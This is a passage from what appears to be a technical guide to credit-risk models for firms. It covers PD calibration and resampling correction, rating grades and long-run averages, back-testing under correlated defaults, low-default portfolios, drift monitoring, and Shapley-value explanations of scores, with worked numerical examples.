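Analysts also use formal tests of calibration. The classic chi-square test compares expected and actual defaults in groups of firms with identical ratios, but it is unreliable when every firm has its own combination of ratios. In the master's thesis *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Ebrahim (2026) compared about 30 tests in simulations. Several detected badly fitting models without raising too many false alarms, but Ebrahim concludes that analysts also need calibration plots because formal tests often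 miss faults that a plot reveals.

### Correcting for a resampled training set

If a builder trained the model on a sample with too many failures, simple arithmetic can restore the level. The correction works on odds:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of failure in the population ÷ odds of failure in the sample)

Suppose half the firms in the training data had failed, the true base rate is 1%, and the model gives a firm a PD of 30%:

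model's odds = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429

corrected odds = 0.429 × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.00433

corrected PD = 0.00433 ÷ 1.00433 ≈ 0.43%

It is tempting to divide every PD by 50 instead, since failures are 50 times as common in the sample. This gives the wrong answer for all but average firms:

| Model's PD | Correct PD | PD divided by 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.43% | 0.6% |
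| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 1.8% |

The shortcut does the most harm when it is applied to the riskiest firms. At the example loan's 3.2% cut-off, a lender using the shortcut would approve a firm with an estimated PD of 1.8%, although the firm's correct PD is 8.3%.

In a logistic regression, the correction only requires subtracting 4.6, the logarithm of 99, from the constant term. A class weight of 99 needs the same correction. The formula is exact only if the builder chose failed firms at random from all failures and survivors at random from all survivors. Matching survivors to failures by size, or creating artificial failures with SMOTE, changes the sample in other ways, so the builder has to check the resulting probabilities against real default rates.

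The corrected PD is only as accurate as the base rate. If 2% of the lender's borrowers default instead of 1%, the firm's PD roughly doubles to 0.87%. The lender should therefore estimate the base rate from its own borrowers, using its own definition of default, rather than take it from national insolvency statistics.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If the cause of the error is unknown, the builder can estimate the correction from data. Platt scaling fits the intercept and slope described above on firms the model did not train on, then uses them to adjust every new PD. Separate firms are needed because a flexible model's PDs for its training firms are too close to those firms' known outcomes.

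For the 10,000 firms in the table, Platt scaling gives a slope of about 1.05 with a standard error of 0.10. This is within one standard error of 1, so a builder could keep the slope at 1 and correct only the intercept.

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the correction except that a higher score never means a lower PD. It starts from the observed default rates and merges neighbouring groups whose rates are in the wrong order. In the table, the third group has a lower default rate than the second, so the method merges them and gives both a PD of 7 ÷ 4,000, or 0.18%. The other groups keep their observed rates. In practice, the algorithm starts with individual firms and merges them into groups that share the same PD.

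Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs many more failures. The relative error in a default rate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. With 25 failures, the 95% range for the overall level runs from about 68% to 148% of the estimate, and with 100 it runs from 82% to 122%. Platt scaling uses all the failures to estimate two numbers, while isotonic regression estimates each step from only the failures in that step. If 100 failures are split evenly across ten steps, the PD for each step could easily be a third too high or too low.

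As a rough guide, a lender with 20 to 50 failures should correct only the intercept. Platt scaling becomes reasonable at 50 to 100 failures, and isotonic regression at several hundred. Isotonic regression gives a PD of zero to every firm that scores as safer than all the firms that failed, so the lender would make no allowance for loss on loans to them. To avoid this, the lender should merge the lowest steps or set a minimum PD.

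Both methods adjust the model to the years in the calibration data. If all the failures come from one good year, the PDs will be right for that year and too low for the next recession.

### Rating grades and long-run averages

Many banks sort borrowers into rating grades and give every firm in a grade the same PD. *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, part of a 2006 EU directive that the Capital Requirements Regulation has since replaced, required at least seven grades for borrowers not in default. Grades discard some information, but a bank can compare the PD of each grade with the share of its firms that defaulted.

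In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects firms in the same grade to have reasonably similar risk. If construction firms in one grade default much more often than the other firms in it, the grade is too mixed. The ECB accepts a very fine grading scale only if the bank can show from its default data that the grades differ in risk. To tell a grade with a 1.0% default rate from one with 1.3%, a bank needs about 10,000 firm-year records in each, even if defaults are independent.

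To set the PDs used for capital requirements, a bank calculates each grade's default rate for every year and averages these rates over a long period. The yearly rate is the number of firms that default during the year divided by the number that were not in default at its start. Under the ECB's guide, a firm that repays its loan and leaves in March still counts as one full firm in the denominator.

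The average gives each year the same weight. Suppose a grade has 5 defaults among 1,000 firms in one year and 15 among 500 in the next. The yearly rates of 0.5% and 3.0% average 1.75%, but pooling the firms gives 1.33%. Pooling would understate the long-run rate if the bank had more borrowers in good years than in bad ones.

The choice of years matters even more. Suppose a grade's default rate is 0.6% in good years and 2.2% in bad ones, and 5 of the last 20 years were bad. The long-run average is

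0.75 × 0.6% + 0.25 × 2.2% = 1.0%

A bank whose own records cover eight years, only one of them bad, would get an average default rate of 0.8%. The ECB expects such a bank to adjust the figure upwards, unless it can show that its default rates do not depend on the economy. The bank also has to compare its average with one for 2008 to 2018, which includes the financial crisis. If its average is lower, it must justify the difference or revise the figure, although the reference average is not a formal minimum.

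### Point-in-time and through-the-cycle PDs

A point-in-time PD is the chance of default over the next year under present economic conditions. A through-the-cycle PD is the average of that chance over good and bad conditions. For the grade above, the through-the-cycle PD is always 1.0%, while the point-in-time PD is 0.6% at the start of a good year and 2.2% at the start of a bad one, assuming the bank can foresee which kind of year it will be.

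In a point-in-time system, a recession moves many firms to worse grades, and the default rate within each grade stays fairly steady. In a through-the-cycle system, most firms keep their grades during a recession, and the default rate within each grade rises. Most real systems fall between the two. The ECB wants grades to reflect risk over about two to three years and to take account of plausible changes in the economy. A firm whose own finances worsen should still move to a worse grade.

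A bank usually needs both kinds of PD. IFRS 9 provisions must reflect current conditions and forecasts, and the price of a one-year loan should too. Capital requirements use long-run averages, partly so that they do not jump in every recession. A bank that priced one-year loans with the through-the-cycle PD of 1.0% would charge too much in good years and too little at the start of a bad one.

### Eighteen defaults in a grade of 1,000

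In a back-test, a bank compares the probabilities of default (PDs) it assigned at the start of a year with the defaults that followed. For example, a grade might contain 1,000 firms with a PD of 1%, of which 18 default.

If defaults are independent, the bank should expect ten, with a standard deviation of about three. The chance of 18 or more is about 1.4%, which suggests that the PD is too low. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) prescribe a similar calculation, called the Jeffreys test, for each grade and for the whole portfolio. The test also assumes independent defaults, and here it gives a p-value of about 1%.

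But defaults are not independent, because a recession hurts many firms at once. The standard way to allow for this is the one-factor model, a simplified relative of Merton's model of company assets. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, write the change in a firm's asset value as

change in value = √ρ × S + √(1 − ρ) × firm's own part

S is the state of the economy, which is the same for all firms, and each firm's own part is independent of other firms' parts. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The asset correlation ρ sets how much the change in a firm's value depends on the economy. A firm defaults if this change falls below a threshold, which is −2.33 for a PD of 1%.

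For a given state of the economy, a large grade has a default rate of

default rate = N[(N⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × S) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

N is the same normal probability as in Merton's formulas, and N⁻¹ reverses it, turning a probability into a threshold. Pluto and Tasche use a correlation of 0.12, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for corporate loans. The economy is worse than S = −1.645 in only 5% of years, so the 95th percentile of the default rate is

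N[(−2.33 + 0.346 × 1.645) ÷ 0.938] = N(−1.87) ≈ 3.1%

The grade's 1.8% default rate is well below this. In the one-factor model, 18 or more defaults occur in about 15% of years even when the 1% PD is correct, so the result is not alarming.

The same formula can turn a through-the-cycle PD into a point-in-time one. If the bank expects an economy one standard deviation worse than average, the PD of 1% becomes 1.7%. In an average year, with S at zero, the default rate is 0.66%, because a few very bad years raise the long-run average. The default rate is below the PD in about two years out of three, so a bank that has seen fewer defaults than predicted for several years running should not assume that its PDs are too high.

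### How little one year of defaults can prove

Allowing for correlation prevents false alarms, but it also makes real errors hard to detect. Suppose the true PD of the grade is 2%, twice what the bank assigned:

| Assumption about defaults | Defaults needed to reject a PD of 1% | Chance of rejecting it if the true PD is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | about 85% |
| Asset correlation of 0.12 | about 31 | about 20% |

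A bank that had halved all its PDs would pass the second test in four years out of five. The 85% in the first row also assumes independent defaults, so it is not a real alternative.

Adding borrowers hardly improves the chance of detecting the error, because 10,000 firms go through the same recession as 1,000. Adding years helps more, and ten independent years of defaults raise the chance to roughly 70%. But bad years tend to follow one another, so ten actual years contain less information than ten independent ones.

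The result also depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.05, the 95th percentile falls from 3.1% to about 2.2%. Because a higher correlation makes a PD harder to reject, the bank should fix the value before it sees the defaults, and should not let the people who built the model choose it. This matters especially to supervisors, because banks can reduce their required capital by understating PDs.

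Testing many grades, by contrast, makes false alarms more likely. If every PD is correct and the grades are independent, a bank that tests 15 grades at the 5% level still has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. A recession can make most of the grades fail the test together.

For these reasons, passing a back-test is weak evidence that a PD is right. Similarly, the ECB's 2026 guide says that when a bank calibrates PDs partly on outside data, they may differ materially from its own default rates even if a test finds no statistically significant difference. The guide also treats PDs that are too low in several neighbouring grades as a systematic error, however small the gaps. That check needs long-run averages, because in a single bad year all the grades will have more defaults than predicted.

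### Portfolios with almost no defaults

A bank that lends only to very safe or very large companies may go years without a default. Its observed default rate is then zero, which understates the probability of default (PD). Pluto and Tasche instead estimate the highest PD at which a year without defaults would still be plausible.

If 300 independent firms each have a given PD, the chance that none defaults is (1 − PD)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the highest acceptable PD is the one that makes this chance 5%:

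PD = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A clean record for 300 firms is therefore compatible with a PD of about 1%.

With several grades, Pluto and Tasche assume only that the bank has ranked them correctly. Suppose grade A, the safest, has 100 firms, grade B has 400 and grade C has 300, and none defaults. The highest possible PD for A is one equal to the PDs of B and C, so the calculation for A can use all 800 firms. B uses the 700 firms in B and C, while C has only its own 300. This gives the following upper limits at 95% confidence:

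| Grade | One year, independent defaults | One year, correlation of 0.12 | Five years, correlation of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37% | 1.31% | 0.16% |
| B | 0.43% | 1.45% | 0.18% |
| C | 0.99% | 2.78% | 0.37% |

Correlation nearly triples the limit for C, because a year without defaults may just have been a good year for the economy. Five such years in a row are much harder to explain by luck, so the limit falls by more than four-fifths. The five-year figures are for the same firms in every year and assume a correlation of 0.3 between the state of the economy in one year and the next. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) explains the assumptions in detail, including the difference between firms that are fully independent and firms that are independent only for a given state of the economy.

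The limit depends on the confidence level as well as the data. For grade C, with independent defaults, it is 0.99% at 95% confidence, 0.46% at 75% and 0.23% at 50%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels, since the usual method of averaging past default rates also has a substantial chance of understating the true PD. But they offer no rule for choosing the level, so a bank could pick one that gives the PD it wants.

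The method can also produce odd results once a few defaults occur. With two defaults in B and one in C, the limits for all three grades exceed the portfolio's actual default rate of 0.375%, even at 50% confidence. Pluto and Tasche suggest scaling the PDs down so that their average matches a limit for the whole portfolio. If C had no defaults and B had two, the limit for C would be lower than the limit for B, which contradicts the ranking. Pluto and Tasche also advise against using the method for a single safe grade in a portfolio that has many defaults elsewhere, because that grade's PD would be a cautious upper limit while the PDs of neighbouring grades would be averages.

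*Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) replaces the confidence level with a prior, a statement of how likely each PD seemed before the data arrived. For 300 independent firms with no defaults, the average estimate is 0.33% if every PD from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely, and 0.17% with the prior used in the Jeffreys test. With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the judgement behind the chosen confidence level or prior.

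Some banks instead match their grades to those of a rating agency and use the agency's default rates, or build a model that reproduces the agency's ratings. The ECB accepts both approaches under conditions, including that the bank must compare its rating criteria with the agency's and check how both rate the borrowers they have in common.

### Margins of conservatism

A margin of conservatism is an amount a bank adds to a PD to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. The EBA's *Guidelines on PD and LGD estimation* (2017) require one in the estimates that banks use to calculate capital requirements. Banks add the margin after they correct known errors, and it does not replace those corrections.

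The bank with eight years of data knows that bad years are under-represented, so it first raises its PD estimate from 0.8% to 1.0%. It then adds a margin because the new estimate is still uncertain. If yearly default rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, an average over eight independent years has a standard error of about 0.24 points. Adding one standard error gives a PD of 1.24%.

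Under the ECB's guide, the margin should grow with the size of the adjustment and the share of the period for which data are missing. It should also be larger if the bank relies heavily on judgement or on outside data that may not match its borrowers. A bank can therefore reduce its margin, and its capital requirement, by collecting better data.

The margin belongs in capital calculations. If the bank also used the PD of 1.24% for pricing, it would overestimate the expected loss on the example loan by about 11,000 a year and might lose a sound borrower to a competitor. Provisions under IFRS 9 also require an unbiased estimate. The bank should store the PD with and without the margin, and judge the model by the PD without it.

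The margin also affects back-tests, because the Jeffreys test in the 2019 instructions uses the final PD, including any margin. For the grade with 18 defaults, a margin that brings the PD to 1.24% raises the p-value from about 1% to about 6%, so the grade would pass at the 5% level even though the underlying estimate had not changed. Under the 2026 guide, banks should also compare default rates with the average PD before the margin.

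## Watching the model as conditions change

A model whose PDs were right when the lender adopted it can go wrong later, a problem known as drift. The lender may attract different borrowers, the general level of default may change, or the link between the inputs and default may change. Suppose a model rates firms only by their debt:

| | Default rate, low debt | Default rate, high debt | Share of firms with high debt | Overall default rate | AUC |
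|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 4% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.65 |
| Different borrowers | 1% | 4% | 70% | 3.1% | 0.60 |
| Different level | 2.0% | 7.7% | 50% | 4.8% | 0.66 |
| Different link | 2% | 3% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.55 |

If the lender takes on more firms with high debt, defaults rise but the model's predicted probabilities of default (PDs) are still right. The AUC falls because the borrowers have become more alike. If a recession doubles every firm's odds of default, the ranking of firms stays the same and the lender only has to recalibrate the model. If debt becomes a weaker sign of risk, the lender needs a new model, even if the overall default rate has not changed.

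### The population stability index

A lender can detect a change in its borrowers without waiting for defaults. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of firms in each score band today with the share when the lender built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
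| Safest | 60% | 45% | 0.043 |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Riskiest | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| PSI | | | 0.12 |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 means little change and one above 0.25 a large shift, so 0.12 is a reason to look for the cause. If the three bands have default probabilities of 0.5%, 2% and 6%, the shift from 60/30/10 to 45/35/20 raises the expected default rate from 1.5% to 2.1%. The reverse shift would lower the expected rate but also give a PSI of 0.12, so the lender has to check how each band changed as well as the PSI.

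The rule of thumb does not adjust for sample size. If a lender sorts 100 new borrowers into ten bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With 1,000 borrowers, the figure is 0.009.

The PSI also misses changes in anything outside the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the example of a scorecard that looks stable while inflation or higher interest rates make its borrowers less able to pay. The PSI can also rise when no borrower has changed, for example, when a new accounting rule adds leases to every firm's liabilities.

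### More defaults, or worse ranking

After defaults occur, the lender can examine how many firms defaulted separately from which ones did. Xu based a monitoring method on this separation in November 2026. Suppose the model gave firm A default odds of 0.04 and firm B odds of 0.01, and exactly one of them defaults. The chance that it was A is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or 80%. If a recession triples both odds, the chance is still 80%. If the calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.5, the actual odds become proportional to the square roots of the model's odds, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chance drops to 67%. The method therefore responds to a weaker link between predicted and actual risk, but not to a general rise in defaults.

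Xu tested it on early repayments of US mortgages in the Freddie Mac database. Simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the variance in a regularly retrained model's monthly AUC in 2004–2015 and 70% in 2016–2025, though the 95% ranges were wide (57–100% and 48–100%). Most movements in a monthly AUC chart may therefore come from chance, the mix of borrowers and the number of events. In separate simulations, AUC and PSI charts with the usual industry thresholds raised an alarm in almost every run, even though the link had not changed.

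Reliable detection is slow. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, Xu's method took a median of 45 months to detect a fall in the slope from 1 to 0.55. A faster alternative took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81% of runs with a large change in the level alone. Corporate lenders have even fewer events to work with. The mortgage samples contained about 300 early repayments a month, while a bank with 10,000 borrowers and a 1% annual default rate would take three years to record 300 defaults.

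### Why recent loans look safe

New loans can show a lower default rate than older ones because they have had less time to fail. Suppose 3% of a bank's loans default within five years, and a tenth of those defaults happen in the first year. Loans made a year ago will then show a default rate of 0.3%. An analyst who compares this with the 3% for loans made five years ago might wrongly conclude that lending has become much safer.

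Yin, Amoaba and colleagues measured this error in *Drift or Immaturity?* (November 2026), using 4.2 million Freddie Mac mortgages, 1.37 million US small-business loans backed by the Small Business Administration, patent applications and court cases. On the mortgages, some models treated every loan that had not yet defaulted as sound. Their predicted default rates for the six most recent years of lending were typically 59–66% off, mostly too low. A common drift detector had the same fault, and more data made it worse because the detector reported a difference between young and old loans with greater confidence.

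The remedy is to divide the observed rate by the share of eventual defaults that had occurred by the same age in older loans. In the example, 0.3% ÷ 0.10 gives back the 3%. A related correction to the training labels cut the error in predicted default rates by 73% on the small-business loans, in a test the researchers registered before downloading the data. On mortgages, it cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% in 2006–2012, when default rates changed tenfold.

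The correction assumes that new loans fail at the same pace as old ones. If a fifth of the defaults now came in the first year, the observed rate would be 0.6% and the estimate 6%, twice the true figure. Yin and colleagues tried to estimate each year's pace from its own early defaults, but this did not significantly improve the results in any of their four datasets.

The problem is milder for a lender that predicts default within one year. It should compare defaults by June with defaults by June in earlier years, and wait for the full year before judging its predicted probabilities of default.

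### Rankings held in 2008, but default rates did not

Christoffersen, Mølgaard and Matin (2018), in *Can Machine Learning Models Capture Correlations in Corporate Distresses?*, followed almost 199,000 Danish firms through the financial crisis. They trained models on earlier years and predicted bankruptcy or compulsory dissolution for each year from 2007 to 2016. Gradient boosting ranked firms best every year, with an average AUC of 0.822 against 0.798 for logistic regression.

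None of these models predicted how the failure rate would change from year to year. The researchers formed 40 yearly portfolios from the customers of four banks and used each model to calculate a failure rate that a portfolio should exceed only 5% of the time, or in about two of the 40 cases. The actual rate exceeded the logistic regression's limit 17 times and the boosted model's 10 times, mostly in 2008 and 2009. Both models assumed that, given their accounts, firms fail independently of one another.

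Adding a hidden factor that raises or lowers every firm's odds of default in a given year made the forecasts reflect this uncertainty better. For 2016, the model with this factor gave a 90% range of 2.2% to 4.0%, while a similar model without it gave 3.0% to 3.2%. The actual rate was 3.18%, just outside the narrower range. The hidden factor could be tested on only that year, so its value in a crisis is still unproven. *Machine learning for corporate default risk* (Sigrist and Leuenberger, 2023) combines such a factor with boosted trees.

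Italian data also suggest that rankings of firms by risk held during the crisis. Rodano, Serrano-Velarde and Tarantino (2017), in *Lending Standards Over the Credit Cycle*, studied the Score, a rating from 1 (safest) to 9 that a central agency calculates from company accounts. About 4% of firms in the four safest categories went bankrupt or fell behind on loans in the following year, compared with about 10% in category 7. Between 2004–2007 and 2008–2009, the rate in category 7 rose by less than one percentage point.

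*Predicting Credit Deterioration*, by Kärnä and Östling Svensson, found the opposite weakness in Swedish banks' PDs, which matched the overall movement of firms into higher risk but explained little of the variation between borrowers.

### Fewer insolvencies in the pandemic

German GDP shrank by about 4% in 2020, but corporate insolvencies fell from 18,749 to 15,841, and then to 13,993 in 2021, according to Destatis. Germany had suspended the duty to file for many firms. Across the euro area, firms also built up cash, which together with public support helped avert a liquidity crisis, according to *The impact of macroeconomic and monetary policy shocks on the default risk* (2024).

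Public support for companies can mislead a lender that recalibrates its model to recent default rates without allowing for that support. Suppose weaker financial statements raise the average predicted probability of default (PD) from 1% to 2%, but support keeps the actual default rate at 0.8%. If the lender scales its PDs down to match and support then ends, it will predict a default rate of 0.8% when 2% of its borrowers default. In Germany, insolvencies were 72% higher in 2025 than in 2021.

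Model tests from those years are hard to interpret. In *Augmenting Bankruptcy Prediction using Reported Behavior of Corporate Restructuring* (2024), more than half of the results were better on data from just before and during the pandemic than on the ordinary test data, although both sets differed greatly from the training data. The paper mentions stimulus and payment holidays as reasons for the low bankruptcy rate. But the rate had already fallen to 1% in 2019, before any pandemic support, so support cannot be the whole explanation. Models that also used companies' reports of restructuring did worse in both periods, possibly because companies reported late.

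### Generative AI and the advantage of market leaders

A new technology such as generative AI may change the link between a firm's characteristics and default before lenders have any defaults to learn from. Buchetti and colleagues found in their ECB working paper of October 2026 that banks cut PDs in the industries most exposed to it but narrowed the advantage of market leaders.

For each standard deviation of public attention to AI, banks cut their estimated probabilities of default (PDs) by about 7% for firms that relied less on labour and 3% for those that relied more on it. Banks that already specialised in an industry cut PDs for its firms by 11–16% more than other lenders to the same firm did, while a long relationship with the firm made no difference. Lending moved in the same direction as the PDs. In highly exposed markets, market leaders' drawn credit fell by about 3.8% relative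 to that of the smallest competitor.

The reordering of firms also predicted late payment. Over the following year, leaders' advantage in avoiding it narrowed by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, against a base rate of 8.2%. The result held after controlling for the average PD that a firm's banks had already assigned, so banks may have moved these PDs in the right direction but not far enough. Alternatively, reduced credit may have caused some of the late payments, since the study does not separate lenders' decisions from borrowers' demand. It also measures AI exposure by industry, not by whether a firm uses AI.

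Other evidence covers lenders' intentions or borrowers' exposure, but not later defaults. GlobeSt's *AI Exposure Emerges as Factor in Bank Lending Decisions* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve survey in which most banks said they were less likely to lend to businesses harmed by AI. Hurlin and Pérignon, in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, found that the household borrowers with the safest scores were the most exposed to losing income because of AI. A lender can check for a similar change among companies by comparing PDs with actual defaults, separately for market leaders and small competitors.

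### Accounts that firms adjust or falsify

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported total assets of about €5.9 billion and equity of €1.9 billion for 2018, so its liabilities were 67% of assets, slightly below the example firm's 70%. On 22 June 2020 it said that €1.9 billion it had counted as cash in trustee accounts probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. Subtracting that sum from the 2018 assets raises liabilities to about 99% of assets. That figure is rough, because the missing sum comes from the 2019 accounts, which the auditor refused to approve.

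Wirecard's share price gave little warning, as investors still valued the company at about €13 billion on 17 June 2020, the day before it disclosed the auditor's doubts. The clearest warnings came from outside the accounts. The Financial Times had published allegations of false accounting since early 2019, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's reported business in a special audit. A lender can also ask the bank that holds a borrower's cash to confirm the balance.

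*Detecting corporate vulnerabilities*, by Dierick, Allali and Santoni, tested whether banks' PDs reflect signs of accounting manipulation, as measured by the Beneish M-Score. The score combines warning signs such as unpaid invoices growing faster than sales. Across 1,349 listed European firms in 2019–2022, it had almost no correlation with PDs (−0.02). But among the 8.9% of observations above the warning threshold, PDs were 0.37 percentage points higher for each standard deviation by which the M-Score was worse.

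Banks may have spotted the manipulation in those cases, or the firms may have looked weak in other ways. The M-Score also flags honest firms, so the study does not show how well PDs detect fraud. The longer paper, *Earnings manipulation and probability of default* (Santoni, Allali and Dierick, 2026), concludes that any effect on PDs comes with a delay.

Firms could also adjust their accounts just enough to reach a better score. Rodano and colleagues checked whether unusually many Italian firms fell just above an important cut-off. They found a jump only in 2008, and no sign that firms above the cut-off had made more use of a new law that let companies revalue their assets. The agency that produced the score kept its formula secret, so the result may not apply to a score that borrowers can calculate themselves.

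### Credit withdrawn because of a score

That cut-off separates category 6 from category 7, the first category that Italian banks class as substandard. Firms just above and just below it are nearly identical, so the label probably causes any difference in their credit. In 2004–2007 the difference was small and not statistically significant. In 2008–2009, firms just above the cut-off received 31% more bank credit and produced up to 40% more than firms just below it.

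This is strong evidence that a score can change a borrower's prospects as well as measure them. It does not show that firms below the line defaulted more often, although losing credit could plausibly have had that effect. If they did, a model trained on those years would overstate how well their accounts predicted default. A bank can make the same comparison around its own cut-offs if it has enough firms near them and keeps the scores it used at the time.

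### Many lenders with similar models

If several lenders use the same model, they make the same mistakes. Suppose three banks each refuse 10% of sound firms. With independent errors, all three would refuse one sound firm in 1,000, but with a shared model they would all refuse one in ten. *Good AI, bad for banks?* (Kerbl, 2025) summarises reports by five institutions, including the IMF and the ECB, and lists herding among the AI risks they mention most often. This argument describes what could happen and isn't based on measurement.

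The Italian Score is the nearest real case of many banks sharing one formula, since its subscribers provided 73% of credit to small and medium-sized firms in 2004. But the way banks were funded also contributed to the loss of credit. Investors charged banks more for funding if they held many substandard loans, and in the crisis the banks that relied most on short-term market funding cut such lending most. Banks with different models might therefore have reacted to the same label in the same way.

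Machine learning may also change how banks treat borrowers in a crisis. Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) found that Italian firms with long bank relationships got more credit and lower interest rates during the pandemic. This protection was weaker at banks that used machine learning to assess borrowers, but only 14 of the 124 banks did so by the end of the study. The specialist banks also view AI differently from one another, which suggests that European lenders' PDs still differ widely.

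### A monitoring schedule

For a bank with 10,000 corporate borrowers and about 100 defaults a year, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Monthly | Missing or outdated inputs; PSI of the scores and of each main input |
| Quarterly | Late payments and defaults, comparing loans of the same age |
| Yearly | Calibration intercept and slope, and AUC, overall and by industry and size; comparison with a simple logistic regression |
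| Immediately | New accounting or insolvency rules, public support for firms, purchase of another lender's loans, discovery of falsified accounts |

With 100 defaults, the intercept and slope each have a standard error of about 0.10, so smaller movements mean little. Xu's tolerance of 0.10 for the intercept would be too strict here. The following triggers are starting points that the bank should adapt and fix in advance:

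| Action | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Investigate | PSI above 0.10, or a main input missing twice as often as in the training data |
| Recalibrate | Intercept more than 0.2 from zero (PDs roughly 20% too high or too low), with the slope near its original value |
| Rebuild | Slope more than 0.2 below its original value in two yearly checks, or a newly trained model better on later data by a margin set in advance |
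| Withdraw | A key input wrong or unavailable, ranking no better than the simple model's, or borrowers of a kind absent from the training data |

The recalibration trigger suits PDs used for pricing and provisions, but not the long-run average PDs used for capital. While public support lasts, the lender should record any reduction in PDs as a separate adjustment with an end date, so that it can restore the old level when support ends.

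A bank cannot wait for a year of default data before withdrawing a model whose inputs are wrong. It therefore needs a tested fallback, such as the logistic regression from the yearly comparison, and enough staff to review the largest loans by hand until a new model is ready.

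## Explaining a score and deciding when people may overrule it

Different people need different explanations of a model's PDs. The developer is looking for faults. If the date of a firm's last registry entry drives the PDs, for example, the model has probably learned from something recorded after the default. The validator, who checks the model independently of its developer, wants to know which inputs matter across all borrowers and whether their effects make economic sense. A credit officer needs to see why one firm's PD is 6% and not 2%, to check the figures responsible and notice any relevant information the model lacks. A refused firm wants to know which facts counted against it, whether they are correct and what would change the decision.

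The developer and the validator mostly need a global explanation, which covers the model's overall behaviour, while the officer and the firm need a local explanation of a single prediction. Members of an industry group discussed this distinction in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Either kind can be hard to provide. Tom Mutton, a Bank of England official, told a UK parliamentary committee that in a survey of financial firms, only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used.

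### Dividing a prediction between two inputs

The most common local explanations use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants. SHAP, a widely used method and software package, applies them to a model's inputs. Suppose a lender refuses a firm with heavy debt and low interest cover (operating profit divided by interest expense). The model gives these results:

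| Inputs known | Log-odds of default | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Debt alone | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Interest cover alone | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| Both | −2.0 | 11.9% |

To calculate a result without an input, the program replaces the firm's figure with those of other firms and averages the predictions. The effect of debt depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. If debt comes first, it raises the log-odds by 1.0, from −4.0 to −3.0. If it comes second, it raises them by 1.4, from −3.4 to −2.0. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

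debt: (1.0 + 1.4) ÷ 2 = 1.2

interest cover: (0.6 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 0.8

The contributions add up to 2.0, the difference between −4.0 and −2.0. Together, the two weaknesses raise the log-odds by 0.4 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits this extra 0.4 equally between them.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to evaluate, so programs estimate the contributions for most models. For decision trees, a shortcut gives exact results. The contributions also depend on the comparison group. If the other firms were all approved borrowers with average log-odds of −4.5, the contributions would add up to 2.5. An explanation should therefore specify the comparison group.

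### A contribution is not a cause

If the refused firm's debt fell to the level of the comparison firms and its interest cover stayed low, the log-odds would fall by 1.4, to −3.4, rather than by the 1.2 the firm might expect. The PD would then be about 3.2%, at the cut-off for the example loan. Improving interest cover alone would leave the PD at 4.7%, which is still too high. To tell a firm what would change the decision, a lender should rerun the model with realistic new figures, including the effect of lower debt on interest payments.

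Even that calculation predicts only how the model would respond. The model has learned that indebted firms fail more often, which is partly because firms in trouble borrow to survive. If the refused firm repaid its debt by selling its most profitable factory, its PD might fall while its true risk rose. *ARCADIA* (Maturo, Riccio and colleagues, 2025) points out that models built on such correlations cannot reliably answer whether a different capital structure would have prevented a default. Important causes, such as the quality of management, are often missing from the data.

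Maturo and colleagues looked for causes by having a language model propose cause-and-effect diagrams, then testing these against Italian company accounts. Their method never placed an effect before its cause in time, whereas the output of rival algorithms needed heavy pruning. Correct timing is necessary for a causal link but doesn't prove one, so a lender should not yet base advice to borrowers on such diagrams.

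### Related ratios and retrained models

Many accounting ratios contain nearly the same information. Equity divided by assets, for example, is simply 1 minus liabilities divided by assets. A model can use either ratio, or half of each, and make identical predictions. The explanations would differ:

| | Liabilities ÷ assets | Equity ÷ assets | Interest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
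| Retrained model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Retraining a model can change the apparent main reason for refusing a firm from debt to interest cover, even when neither the firm nor its probability of default (PD) has changed. This can easily happen with random forests and boosted trees, because small changes in the training sample affect which of two similar ratios a tree picks.

Related ratios cause another problem when the program replaces one input at a time. It may combine the firm's own liabilities of 90% of assets with another firm's equity of 40%. No such firm can exist, so the training data contained none, but the model's prediction for this combination still enters the average.

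A lender can reduce both problems by treating related ratios as one group. In the table, the two debt ratios together contribute 1.2 in both models. The lender can also retrain the model on, say, 20 random samples of its data and count how often each firm's main reason stays the same. If the reason changes in half of the retrained models, the lender should not present it to the firm as the explanation.

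### Testing explanations against a known answer

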